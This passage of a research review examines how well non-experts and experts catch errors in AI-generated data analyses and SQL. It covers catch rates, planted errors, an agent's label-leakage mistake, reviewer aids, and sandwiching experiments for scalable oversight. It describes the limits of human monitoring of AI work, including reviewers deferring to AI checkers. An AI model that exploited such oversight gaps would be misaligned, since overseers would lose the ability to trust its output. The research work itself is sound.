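The alternatives had better results elsewhere in the survey, where participants who saw them found the most flaws by a large margin, even though those flaws had no direct connection with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may lead people to engage more deeply with the whole analysis, and they call this early evidence. Whether participants recognised an alternative as better than the model's choice was unrelated to their professional experience or the time they spent on the task. This is weak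 evidence against the idea that the weaker reviewers just didn't try, since a real relationship could easily go unnoticed in a group this small.

Like an incomplete fault tree, a list of alternatives that leaves out the option that matters may also reassure the reader that somebody has already considered the possibilities. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this risk for analyses that claim to show cause and effect. Before prompting the AI, the user answers a limited set of checkable questions about the method and the data, which should let a non-expert see when the data can't support the claim. The questions would ask directly about some things that might otherwise be left out. An experiment testing these questions, or any checklist, would have to use questions written before anyone had seen the errors. The proposal includes a separate methods check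 that the user can't carry out herself, which suggests that the questions alone wouldn't be enough.

### What is missing for a sandwiching experiment

Judged by the five conditions for an oversight study, the surveys mostly provide the non-expert baseline, which is what non-experts notice when they read an analysis with little or no help. They have no expert baseline on the same task. An experienced analyst who read the same prose, without data or code, would surely have missed some of the flaws too, but nobody knows how many. If the professionals had found 20% of the flaws and the analyst 60%, the shortfall would be mainly due to skill, whereas if she had found only 25%, it would be mostly due to the format. Virk and Liu also didn't formally assess the participants' own abilities. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT to make charts, has a similar gap because the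 researchers screened out anyone with formal training but didn't measure data literacy with a validated test.

The surveys also don't measure a false alarm rate, which for a list of mistakes would be the share of objections that are unfounded. Without one, the second survey can't show whether a new format improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious. Experts might disagree about which objections are unfounded. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only weakly on whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine.

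It is also unclear whether Llama could have done better, which the alternatives could have helped to answer. If Llama can propose the better method when asked for options, it had an ability it didn't use, and a non-expert who picks that method has done some real oversight. If a person had to supply the method, the non-expert was relying on an expert's help.

The model's age also limits the surveys. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports that checks of 77,272 claims in memos by four newer AI agents refuted only 1.2–1.8%, depending on the agent. Each memo contains about 50 to 60 claims, so this still averages 0.6 to 1.1 refuted claims per memo. Most of the refuted claims were wrong numbers, which a reviewer can look up. But checking claims one at a time reveals little about what a memo omits.

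## Observed reviews by working analysts

In two studies, researchers watched employees of large technology companies think aloud while they worked on AI analyses. Like business professionals who see only a description in prose, these employees missed many errors, and those who missed them included some of the experienced programmers and data scientists. They ought to catch more than the business professionals do, because they analyse data at work and can open the tables and the code.

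### Reviews of Code Interpreter's answers

Alex and his 5 returns were invented, but Gu and colleagues also put his question and nine others to 22 employees of a software company who had experience with data analysis. Nine were very comfortable with programming. The other 13 were at most somewhat comfortable, and one of them had never coded.

The researchers wanted mistakes that a real assistant had made. They gave GPT-4 660 questions that data scientists had written about public datasets and picked 50 of the more complex ones it got wrong. They then gave these to OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs code on uploaded files, and it got 22 of the 50 wrong. The study used eight wrong analyses and two correct ones.

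Each participant reviewed one to four analyses in about 40 minutes. They could read the assistant's explanation and code, sort and filter the original data, and open a table for each intermediate step. They also had a description of the goal, because in the study's scenario an intern had typed the question. They couldn't ask the assistant anything. A practice task contained an error, so everyone knew errors occurred.

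The participants carried out 52 reviews, 39 of them on wrong analyses. Gu and colleagues were studying how people work and don't report how often the verdicts were right. Their appendix lists the steps of every review, including whether the reviewer noticed a possible problem. The following figures come from counting those entries and are not stated in the paper. In 11 of the 39 reviews of wrong analyses, more than a quarter, the participant noticed no problem. Ten of those reviews ended in a verdict, and in the other the participant was still undecided.

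Participants may have missed a larger share of errors in the end. They could notice a problem other than the real error, or notice the error and then decide that it didn't matter, and the appendix uses the same code for accepting an analysis as for rejecting it. Participants also became suspicious in 6 of the 13 reviews of correct analyses. If every suspicion counted as a flag, the catch rate would be 72% and the false alarm rate 46%, and these reviewers would beat deference only if more than 39% of analyses were wrong. Participants probably dropped some unfounded suspicions after checking, so the final false alarm rate could be much lower.

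Programming skill made little difference. Participants who were very comfortable with programming noticed no problem in 4 of 18 reviews of wrong analyses, compared with 7 of 21 for everyone else, a gap that chance could easily produce. In one task, the assistant had to find hotels whose ranking had dropped since 2021. It stated its assumption that a column named "2021" held the rank for that year, but the column was only a flag. The program manager who had never coded noticed a problem, while a software engineer with seven years' experience did not.

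The kind of error seems to have mattered more. Participants noticed nothing wrong in 1 of 14 reviews where the assistant had misread the data, 5 of 15 where it had made a calculation error, and 5 of 10 where it had misread the question. The last group covers only two questions. One was about the November returns, and two of four participants got it wrong in the same way as Alex. People who type their own questions may do better, since they don't have to learn the goal from a description.

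Two of the data errors were omissions. The assistant left "Nivea Men" products out of a list of top-rated Nivea products, and in another task it ignored valid data in neighbouring columns. Analysts noticed a possible problem in all eight reviews of these analyses. This is a small but encouraging sign that people can notice omissions when they can see the data.

### Why participants accepted wrong answers

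In 41 of the 52 reviews, participants started by reading the explanation or the code to work out what the assistant had done. They often turned to the data only after something had bothered them. This order is risky because a reviewer who finds the procedure sensible may never form an independent idea of the answer.

Participant P15, a program manager who works with spreadsheets daily, reviewed the November question. P15 sensibly began by going through the original orders by hand, but relied on the assistant's explanation and code to decide what the result should look like. The result table matched that expectation, so P15 accepted the answer. The two were bound to match because both came from the assistant's reading of "items".

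P17, a software engineer with 15 years' experience, reviewed an analysis of flights to the busiest destination. The assistant had applied its filters in the wrong order and counted rows of bookings as separate flights. P17 was sceptical at first because the result table contained so little information, but decided the result "looked more or less correct" after comparing the explanation and code with the data. P10, who had no experience with Python, noticed a problem in the same analysis because 2,800 flights in a day seemed like a lot. That suspicion came from general knowledge, so the assistant's explanation could not have shaped it.

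Checks on the data can also miss errors. P19 reviewed a table of the languages of shows in each genre and wanted to see whether the percentages added up to 100. According to Gu and colleagues, the assistant had calculated the percentages in the wrong direction, but P19 noticed no problem. The percentages in such a table still add up to 100 along its rows, even if they don't down its columns.

It isn't entirely clear that this analysis was wrong. The question asked for each language's share of the shows in a genre, so the shares within a genre should add up to 100, but the paper describes that result as the error. The description may swap language and genre, or the full goal statement may have differed from the question. Excluding the five reviews of this task, participants noticed nothing in 8 of 34 reviews of wrong analyses (24%).

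### An error that experts built into their own work

In the second study, participants supervised an AI agent while it did the analysis. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, recruited five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. They classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on 28 questions about experience, practice and confidence in seven data-science skills.

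Participants had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring assessment, for which applicants had several days and no AI. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute.

When the researchers simply gave the agent the task in their own trials, it made a serious mistake by labeling people with its own rule and then training models to predict those labels from the same data. For example, if the rule labels people who work late as likely to leave, a model can predict that label very accurately from how late people work. This is a form of label leakage, in which the data used for prediction already contains the answer. The agent's models had a reported accuracy of about 90% or more, but that figure doesn't measure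 how well they predict who would really leave.

Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had this leakage error in their notebooks (4 of 6 experts and 7 of 9 novices), and none of the 11 noticed it. Only two participants showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists. Expertise may be necessary for finding an error like this, but it isn't sufficient. One expert handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Two novices asked the AI itself to check the work, but neither found the leakage.

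The time limit probably explains some of this. Participants who understood their notebooks better completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. Someone who stops to examine how the agent built a label has less time to finish the notebook. A longer session might have shown a larger advantage for experts.

### Eight planted errors

Participants then spent another 30 minutes on two tasks without AI. They edited a plan for an analysis of how employees use Copilot, then wrote a critique of a notebook on the same subject. Ma and colleagues had planted eight errors. Reviewers could find five by reading the text, but had to check a claim against the code or the results to find the other three.

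| Planted error | How to find it | Caught by (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes people who never used Copilot, who are needed for comparison | Read the text | 14 |
| Measures adoption only by the number of active days | Read the text | 12 |
| Compares business units but not levels of seniority | Read the text | 12 |
| Presents correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | Read the text | 8 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | Read the text | 5 |
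| Uses a chart axis that exaggerates tiny differences | Check the values | 3 |
| Describes a cleaning step that the code does not perform | Check the code | 0 |
| Never states that the correlations were close to zero | Check the results | 0 |

The average catch rate was 51% for the errors in the text and 5% for the others. This comparison overstates the difference, because the five errors in the text appeared in both the plan and the notebook, which gave participants two chances to find them. In the notebook alone, the rates were 28% and 5%.

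Catching the last error required comparing the text with the numbers, but not advanced statistics. The correlations were about −0.005, meaning that Copilot use had practically no relationship with the time people spent collaborating. The interpretation covered what a high or a negative correlation would mean but omitted the actual result. All 20 participants missed the error, though with a group this small the true catch rate could still be around 10%.

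Ma and colleagues do not break down these eight catch rates by expertise, but the totals put an upper limit on the experts' catches. None of the eight experts found the last two errors, and at most three found the misleading axis, so the experts made at most 3 of 24 possible catches (12.5%) on these three errors.

These figures may understate what participants noticed. Participants wrote their critique of the notebook as a prompt for the AI's next attempt, and didn't have to run the code. A participant could have seen the odd axis and thought it too minor to mention. Some of the planted errors are also debatable, since a competent analyst might well choose a single measure of adoption for a first report. The researchers did not count unfounded objections, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

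### Trust and confidence

Before the session, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with data analysis and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted it more were also more confident in their finished notebook, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean participants ranked in the same order on both measures). Trust was not clearly related to how complete or valid the notebook was.

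The researchers could score validity for only 17 notebooks, too few to rule out a moderate relationship with quality. Experts also tended to be more trusting, with only one classed as sceptical, so some of the extra confidence may reflect skill. Even so, a manager deciding whether to rely on a review would learn little from the reviewer's confidence.

People's descriptions of their own supervision were not much more reliable. On a five-point scale of human involvement, novices rated their usual way of working about one point higher than the researchers rated their behaviour in the session. Experts' ratings were close to the researchers' on average. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the novices' gap, but researchers studying oversight should still observe what reviewers do instead of asking them how carefully they check.

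### How close the studies come to sandwiching

Neither study set out to test an oversight protocol, and both miss several of the five conditions.

The first condition is that researchers measure everyone's skill on the same tasks. Both teams relied mostly on participants' self-reports, and nobody attempted the analyses without AI for comparison. Ma and colleagues come closer to meeting this condition, because they had experts and novices do the same work and knew what the agent produced by itself.

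Under the second condition, experts take no part until scoring. Gu and colleagues split complicated code into steps and prepared a table for each step, and expert data scientists confirmed that the tables were sufficient for the task. Participants may have done better with this help than they would in their ordinary work, where they wouldn't have it. In the other study, participants reviewed the planted errors without expert help, though the instructions for the main task had warned them about the missing data.

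Neither team compared an oversight protocol with a baseline, so the results can't show which aids would improve review. The studies only partly meet the condition on correctness. Gu and colleagues collected verdicts but didn't publish how accurate the verdicts were. Ma and colleagues scored the notebooks and reported catch rates but not false-alarm rates.

There is some evidence that the AI systems could have done better. Everyone used the same agent, yet four of the 15 trained models avoided label leakage, which suggests that the agent could avoid the error with suitable guidance. The evidence is weaker for Code Interpreter because Gu and colleagues chose questions that both it and GPT-4 had failed, though they accept that more precise prompts might have prevented some of the errors.

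### If experts miss errors too

A sandwiching experiment uses experts both to establish the ground truth and to set the level that non-experts try to reach. A single expert reading through an analysis is not reliable enough for either purpose.

Research suggests that experience with spreadsheets doesn't by itself make people better at finding errors in them. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which individuals found 56% of errors on average. Certified accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones.

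Several reviewers catch more errors than one. The students in Panko's experiment caught 63% of the planted errors alone and 83% in groups of three. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of people who had worked separately and estimated that three of them would together correct 81%. Both figures are well below the 95% that three people would reach if each had an independent 63% chance of catching each error. Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so adding more of them brings diminishing returns. Pooling the reviews of all 20 professionals would not have caught the two planted errors that every one of them missed.

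To find errors like these, somebody has to redo the relevant part of the analysis. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes an analysis and a second works out the results from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's conclusions. Comparing the two versions exposed a defect in the original work for 5.9% of the proposed finance tasks and 16.2% of the law tasks, even though a program had already checked every quotation and calculation. These figures don't show how many of the defects a careful reader would have found, and AI agents may not fail in the same way as people. But redoing the work without seeing the original conclusions avoids P15's mistake of using the assistant's reasoning to predict the answer.

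Because two blind analyses can still share a mistake, Chen and colleagues have a third agent go back to the evidence and check any assumptions the two analyses share. A human study could add the same step to the blind solving that Li and colleagues used for DataSpace.

AI tools can help the experts find possible errors for the list. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of statistical analyses found problems that human reviewers had not raised, such as data in reverse order, missing observations and parameter values that differed between the text and the code. Finding such problems often meant reading and running the code. The experts still have to confirm the findings. When Ma and colleagues used an AI model to help grade their notebooks, two researchers had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had missed label leakage.

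How successful an oversight protocol appears can also depend on the expert standard used. Suppose non-experts find 25% of errors alone and 40% with a checklist. If one expert with the same half hour finds 55%, the checklist closes half of the gap. If three experts who redo the calculations find 85%, it closes a quarter. Both comparisons are useful, but the second is closer to the standard that Bowman and colleagues set for the experts.

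## Controlled experiments on what reviewers are shown

To test whether a different display helps reviewers, researchers give some people an aid and others a plainer view of the same work. The aid serves as a simple oversight protocol and the plainer view as its baseline. The experiments so far use short claims and database questions with one right answer, which are easy to score.

### Claims linked to their calculations

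Suppose a chatbot that analyses an online shop's traffic reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users leave between filling a cart and checking out. A manager can't tell whether this means 31.3% of all South African mobile users or only of those who filled a cart. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that shows, without code, how the chatbot calculated such a figure. When the manager points at the number, a panel shows that 67.3% of the users filled a cart, 36% reached the checkout, and the chatbot subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all South African mobile users. Among those who had filled a cart, 46.5% dropped out.

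Law and colleagues tested the panel in two online experiments with 90 people each, all with jobs related to data analysis. Participants rated how accurate each of ten statements about an online shop seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw Python code with its output, and a third saw the panel.

In the first experiment, every statement was correct. The average rating was 2.55 with the panel, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with no explanation. These ratings are weak evidence about oversight, because an aid that made people believe everything would produce the same result. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites one study in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, correct or not, and another in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking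 was worth the effort.

In the second experiment, the researchers put errors into four of the ten statements.

| What participants saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Panel with errors highlighted | 2.79 | −2.17 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |

People with no explanation found the wrong statements slightly more convincing than the correct ones. People with the panel told them apart very well.

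### Evidence and answers

In the second experiment, the panel showed the calculation, but the researchers also marked each wrong claim in red, both in the statement and in the panel. A participant could have judged all ten statements correctly by ignoring the calculation and treating red as wrong. So the experiment shows that people respond to accurate error marks, but it doesn't show that seeing the steps helped them find errors.

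Some aids show reviewers evidence, such as code, an intermediate table or a source passage, and leave them to judge it. Others tell reviewers which claims are wrong. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether someone could have made the aid without knowing where the errors were. Anyone could have listed the steps of the calculation, but the researchers could place the red marks only because they had planted the errors.

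In the prototype that inspired this experiment, a second AI agent recalculates each claim and colours it blue if it seems correct or red if it doesn't. Some of these marks would be wrong, but the experiment in effect simulated an agent that catches every error and raises no false alarms. If a real agent missed an error, it would colour the claim blue, and reviewers might trust the claim more than they would without any aid.

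One of the planted errors shows how capable a checking agent would have to be to produce the marks that participants saw. The erroneous claim was that email brought in 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but 45% was the figure for all ages, because the analysis had left out the age filter. The panel showed the calculation without the filter and highlighted the inconsistency. A checking agent that also left out the filter would have got 45% and coloured the claim blue. To highlight the inconsistency, it would have to notice an omission in somebody else's analysis, which is the hard part of the reviewer's job.

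A cleaner experiment would show different groups the steps alone, the marks alone, both or neither, and would make a few of the marks wrong. There is a hint from another field that evidence would account for some of the benefit. Law and colleagues cite an experiment on factual questions in which links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, especially when the display also highlighted inconsistencies.

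The group shown code is a better test of evidence alone, because nothing marked the errors for them. They rated the correct statements higher and the wrong ones much lower than people who had no explanation did. This is encouraging because 16 of these 30 people described themselves as beginners at coding or had never coded.

They may not have needed to follow the code. In two of the four errors, the calculation was right but the statement misreported the result, for example by saying "over 2,000 times" when the result was 1,844. Anyone could catch that by comparing the statement with the printed output. In the other two, the code lacked a filter, so its output matched the false statement and the same comparison would have made the statement look correct. One participant in this group wrote that the facts mostly matched the code outputs and so seemed accurate. Law and colleagues don't report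 the two kinds of error separately, so it isn't clear whether code helped with both.

They also don't report results by expertise. Of the 90 participants in the second experiment, 26 called themselves beginners at data analysis, or about nine per group if they were spread evenly. Beginners may well have gained as much from the panel as experts did, because following a colour takes no skill. For the same reason, an equal gain would not mean that beginners could oversee an analysis.

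The ratings also can't be used to calculate a catch rate. An average close to zero, like the code group's average for wrong statements, could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the group was confident the statements were wrong and the other half was confident they were right. Measuring a catch rate would have required participants to accept or reject each statement.

### Steps that people can run and correct

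Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested QueryGenie, a tool that turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It lets users check its work but doesn't mark errors. Before writing any SQL, it underlines words in the question and shows which database column it has matched to each one, so the user can correct the match. It then splits the query into small steps and explains each one. The user can run a step, look at the result, and edit the step or ask for a new version.

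This would probably have helped Alex. If the assistant had shown him that it had matched "items" to the column with the number of units, he could have changed the match to product codes before the assistant counted anything.

Twelve people did six tasks with QueryGenie and six with Vanna, a more conventional chat tool. Both tools used GPT-4o, and the tasks came from BIRD, a collection of database questions with known answers. Participants got 65 of 72 answers right with QueryGenie (90.3%) and 48 of 72 with Vanna (66.7%). They took longer with QueryGenie, averaging 203 seconds per task compared with 130. That is about five extra minutes for each wrong answer avoided, a small amount of time if anything important depends on the answer.

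The difference is large, but the participants' checking may not have caused all of it. QueryGenie also makes the model reason in steps and removes irrelevant parts of the database from its instructions, and both could improve the model's answers without human help. If GPT-4o would have scored 85% with users who just clicked through every screen, the participants' checking added about five of the 24 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test that condition, so there is no deference baseline. They call their evaluation preliminary and don't say how much SQL the participants knew.

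Earlier studies of similar aids had mixed results, according to a review by Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. In a study of 30 people, SQLucid, which combines explanations, highlighting and direct editing, raised accuracy to 85%, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools. It also narrowed the gap between novices and experts. But another team compared three aids, including a step-by-step view, with simply editing the generated SQL and found no significant overall difference in accuracy or time. Non-experts found the step-by-step view more useful, though that doesn't mean they caught more errors with it.

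### Experienced users with and without AI

Ipeirotis and Zheng also ran an experiment with 20 professionals and graduate students who already knew SQL. All of them attempted the same 12 BIRD tasks. Ten used a commercial AI interface built on GPT-4o, which displayed its query and let them edit it, and the other ten wrote their queries by hand.

The AI group answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the people writing by hand. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the data are compatible with anything from a 39-point loss to a 2-point gain. Without one person whose system timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks, the AI group scored 50%, and the evidence for a difference is weaker (p = 0.14). The AI group took 31% less time per query, so both groups produced a similar number of correct answers per hour (4.6 with AI and 4.2 without).

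These figures replace those in the first version of the paper, which had the opposite result for accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng dropped the earlier figures because they couldn't trace them to the raw data. While checking the answer key for the new version, they found that one task had been paired with the query for a different question, and fixing the error changed ten of the 240 grades.

Slightly more than half of the AI group's wrong answers were silent errors. One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people in the AI group submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors called Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. All four knew some SQL and could see the query. A list of the matching names would probably have revealed the mistake, because it would have included Abigail Adams.

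The experiment can't show whether these people were poor reviewers of AI queries, because the system did not record the model's first attempt at each query. It is therefore unknown how often users fixed a wrong query or broke a correct one, or whether accepting every first attempt would have scored above or below 46%.

The recordings suggest that a manager shouldn't rely on how satisfied a reviewer sounds. Four people in the AI group left usable audio. They made positive remarks during 23 tasks and got 10 of those wrong. They solved 31% of the tasks on which they voiced confusion and 67% of the others. Confusion may therefore be the more informative signal, though the sample is tiny.

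### Beginners debugging with a strong model

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to repair complex queries that ran normally but gave wrong results. Eight were beginners with less than a year of SQL experience. Each person had up to 20 minutes per query. They could use ChatGPT and a search engine for three queries, but only the search engine for the fourth.

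With ChatGPT, participants finished 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of the repairs were correct. Without it, they finished 5 of 16, and one repair was correct. ChatGPT clearly seems to have helped, even allowing for the uneven design.

The result looks much worse when compared with simply deferring to the model. Sullivan and colleagues also gave the task description and the faulty query to GPT-5.4, the model that most participants used. It repaired each of the four queries correctly in 90–100% of trials, but averaged 80% when it also received a description of the database's tables. Participants using ChatGPT repaired the query correctly in 53% of their attempts, or 72% of the attempts they finished. Most would probably have done better by pasting in the whole task and accepting the reply.

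Many participants didn't try to do this. About 41% of the prompts only asked for help in understanding the query or the task, while 26% asked the model to find or fix the error. Of the 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor any information about the database, so the model had no way to determine what the query was supposed to do. Some participants withheld information on purpose because they wanted to learn or to stay responsible for the solution. The low score therefore reflects what participants asked for and how little time they had, as well as how well they judged the model's answers.

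Beginners could settle some questions themselves. One query was meant to find customers whose consumption had grown for three months in a row, but it compared every month with the first month instead of the previous one, so it would have included a customer who used 100 units, then 300, then 200. P14, a beginner, suspected this error and asked ChatGPT to confirm it. P03, another beginner, made up a small dataset and ran a faulty query on it to see where the result went wrong. Both methods depend on knowing the right answer in a simple case, which takes much less knowledge of SQL than writing the query.

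Beginners found it harder to judge a complete solution from the model. Participant P08 said that if ChatGPT just gave him a solution and told him it was correct, "I cannot verify it", so he gave it smaller tasks. He would have built a small test database if he'd had time. Sullivan and colleagues don't break down correctness by experience, so we don't know how often beginners reached the right answer.

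GPT-5.5, which the last three participants used, performed strongly overall but never matched the answer key on one of the four queries when working alone. It seems to have used a different definition of "consecutive months" from the researchers. Reviewers can't resolve that kind of disagreement by checking the SQL alone.

### Why the results differ

People using AI scored 46%, 67% and 90% on questions from BIRD with three different interfaces, all running on GPT-4o. The underlying model therefore can't explain much of the spread. The tasks, the participants and the rest of the software all differed, so the spread can't be attributed to any single feature, but it is probably due partly to differences in what people had to judge.

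Showing the steps of an analysis helps a reviewer who can tell whether a step is right. A shop manager knows whether she meant units or products, and she can check the rows that a November filter kept for any from October. She would have much more trouble with a join, which combines two tables and can duplicate or drop rows without warning. In an exploratory study that Ipeirotis and Zheng describe, people without SQL expertise could check a query by inspecting the results of its parts on a small sample of data, but some struggled to follow the explanations of joins.

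More evidence is not enough if reviewers can't understand it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), business professionals often found the listed alternatives too technical. Length was also a problem in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), where eight people checked AI answers against passages from source documents. They found long passages hard to interpret even when the system had removed everything unnecessary. Some aids avoid these problems by giving reviewers an easier judgement to make, such as choosing among the outputs of several queries.

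Steps are also less helpful for catching omissions. In the email example, a careful reader of an unmarked panel could have noticed the missing age filter, but only because the statement mentioned an age group.

Coloured marks that reveal the answer work so well in an experiment because they avoid all of these difficulties, but somebody has to know the answer first. When a model is more capable than everyone available, no person can place the marks reliably. If another AI places them, reviewers who follow them will repeat its mistakes.

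### How close the experiments come to sandwiching

| Condition | Claim panel (second experiment) | QueryGenie | AI or hand-written SQL | Debugging with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill measured on the same tasks | No | No | Only for people without AI | Model alone, plus one task per person without AI |
| Experts stay out until scoring | No, the marks gave away the errors | Yes | Partly, since hints named the columns to use | Yes |
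| Protocol compared with a baseline | Yes, but not steps without marks | Yes, a plainer AI tool | Yes, working without AI | Only roughly |
| Correctness as the outcome | No, perceived accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model has ability it doesn't reliably use | Not tested | Plausible | Not tested | Yes, in the participants' hands |

The debugging study has the best information about skill, but its model's ability was not really between that of non-experts and experts. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' key almost every time on these repairs, so human oversight could improve little on it. When it had to write two of the queries from scratch, it matched the key in at most 10% of trials. A faulty query may guide the model towards the researchers' reading of the question, which would make repairing one an easier test than it looks.

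None of the experiments combines non-expert reviewers, an aid that reveals only evidence, and a deference baseline. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose a similar experiment, in which researchers plant wrong queries that run normally and measure how often the users of each interface catch them. They also suggest studying people who can't read the query. Such a study would also need correct queries to measure false alarms.

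## Experiments in which non-experts answer simpler questions

Reviewers who are given explanations, step-by-step displays or chat still have to judge whether the analysis is right, which is hard. Researchers can also ask them an easier question whose answer helps settle the hard one. For example, Alex couldn't check the code that returned 5. But if someone had shown him two returned orders, one for three mugs and one for two lamps, and asked how many items had come back, he could have said whether the answer he wanted was 5 or 2.

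*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) describes APEL, a system based on this idea. People who had never used SQL chose between answers on tiny databases, and APEL used their choices to infer which SQL query was correct.

### Choosing between outputs instead of queries

Even experts can struggle to choose between two queries by reading them. One question in the study asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then keeps the names that appear on both lists. This query can give a wrong answer even though it looks right. If Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, it returns "Alice". Anyone who sees those two rows can tell that Alice doesn't belong in the answer.

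APEL finds revealing databases like this one automatically:

1. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produces 4,000 queries for a question. The system drops those that don't run, merges those that give the same results on 1,000 random databases, and keeps the 16 most common groups as candidates. A candidate's prior weight is its share of the queries in these groups.
2. The system looks for a small database on which the likeliest candidates disagree. It generates many large random databases, keeps the one that best separates the candidates, and repeatedly deletes 5% of the rows while trying to preserve the disagreement. The result has at most 30 rows.
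3. A non-programmer sees the question, the small database and up to six possible outputs, and picks the right output or "none of the above".
4. The system raises the weights of the candidates that fit the answer and lowers the others. It then looks for another database, and stops after three questions or once a candidate's weight exceeds 0.9.

Random databases can confuse people. For instance, a database might place the United States in Asia, or list only one person when the question is who is youngest. Zhong and colleagues therefore reused values from real databases and steered the search away from trivial cases.

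### One answer worked through

Let *p*(*s*) be the current weight of candidate *s*, *i* the small database, *s*(*i*) the candidate's output on it, and *r* the annotator's answer. The system updates the weights with Bayes' rule:

new *p*(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × P(*r* | *s*(*i*))

The last factor is the probability that the annotator would give this answer if *s* were the correct query. The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

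Suppose the question asks for the age of the youngest person in section A. Three candidates have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first ignores the section and returns 19, while the others return 23. The annotator can choose 19, 23 or "none of the above". Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that annotators answer correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise pick an option at random. If 23 is right, the annotator therefore chooses it with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. If 19 is right, the annotator chooses 23 by accident with probability 0.1. The annotator answers 23:

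| Candidate | Output | Weight before | Probability of answering 23 | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The candidate the model initially ranked first is now last. The annotator's answer doesn't distinguish between the other two, because both returned 23. If the annotator were again shown three options, this time for another database, and picked an output that only the second candidate produces, that candidate's weight would rise to 0.90.

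To choose a database, the system needs a measure of how much it expects to learn. It uses entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*), which is zero when one candidate has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out. The expected information gain of a database is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

IG(*i*) = *H*(*p*) − E[*H*(*p* after *r*)]

The average E weights each possible answer by its probability. In the example, entropy starts at 1.49 bits and falls to 1.37 after the answer 23 or 0.61 after the answer 19. "None of the above" leaves it unchanged. The average is 1.04, so the question is expected to reduce entropy by about 0.45 bits. The expected reduction would be a full bit if the annotator never made mistakes, and zero if all three candidates gave the same answer on the database.

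Here a person's answer only counts as evidence, whereas in an ordinary review a person who wrongly rejects a correct analysis overrules the model. If one candidate query had a weight of 0.95 and its only rival 0.05, a single answer for the rival would lower the favourite's weight to 0.70, and a second would be needed to put the rival ahead. This protects a good model from mediocre annotators, as long as the weights reflect how likely the model is to be wrong. If Codex misreads a question in the same way almost every time, the correct query starts with little or no weight.

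### What eleven students achieved

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students with no computer science degree and no SQL experience. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and answered questions about 240 requests from SPIDER, a collection in which experts have written an SQL query for each request. The databases had about eight rows on average. Two or three students typically worked on each request, and each student answered about two questions per request.

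Individual answers were correct 72% of the time. The table compares the queries APEL selected with Codex's most common query and the queries SPIDER's experts wrote. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of the 16 candidates was correct.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | APEL | Original experts | Correct candidate available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
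| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students scored 16 points higher than the deference baseline, which is Codex's first choice. They tied with the experts overall, scoring ten points lower on easy requests and ten points higher on hard ones. Each difficulty level covers only part of the 240 requests, so chance may explain some of these differences. But the pattern makes sense, since students can still misread a table on easy requests that experts rarely get wrong.

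The 16 points amount to about 38 more correct queries. This is a net figure, and Zhong and colleagues don't report how often the students' answers replaced a correct query with a wrong one. The students worked through 20 batches of 30 requests, at one to two hours per batch, so each additional correct query took them roughly half an hour to an hour. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend if nobody available can write SQL, but a company with an SQL expert would probably ask the expert instead.

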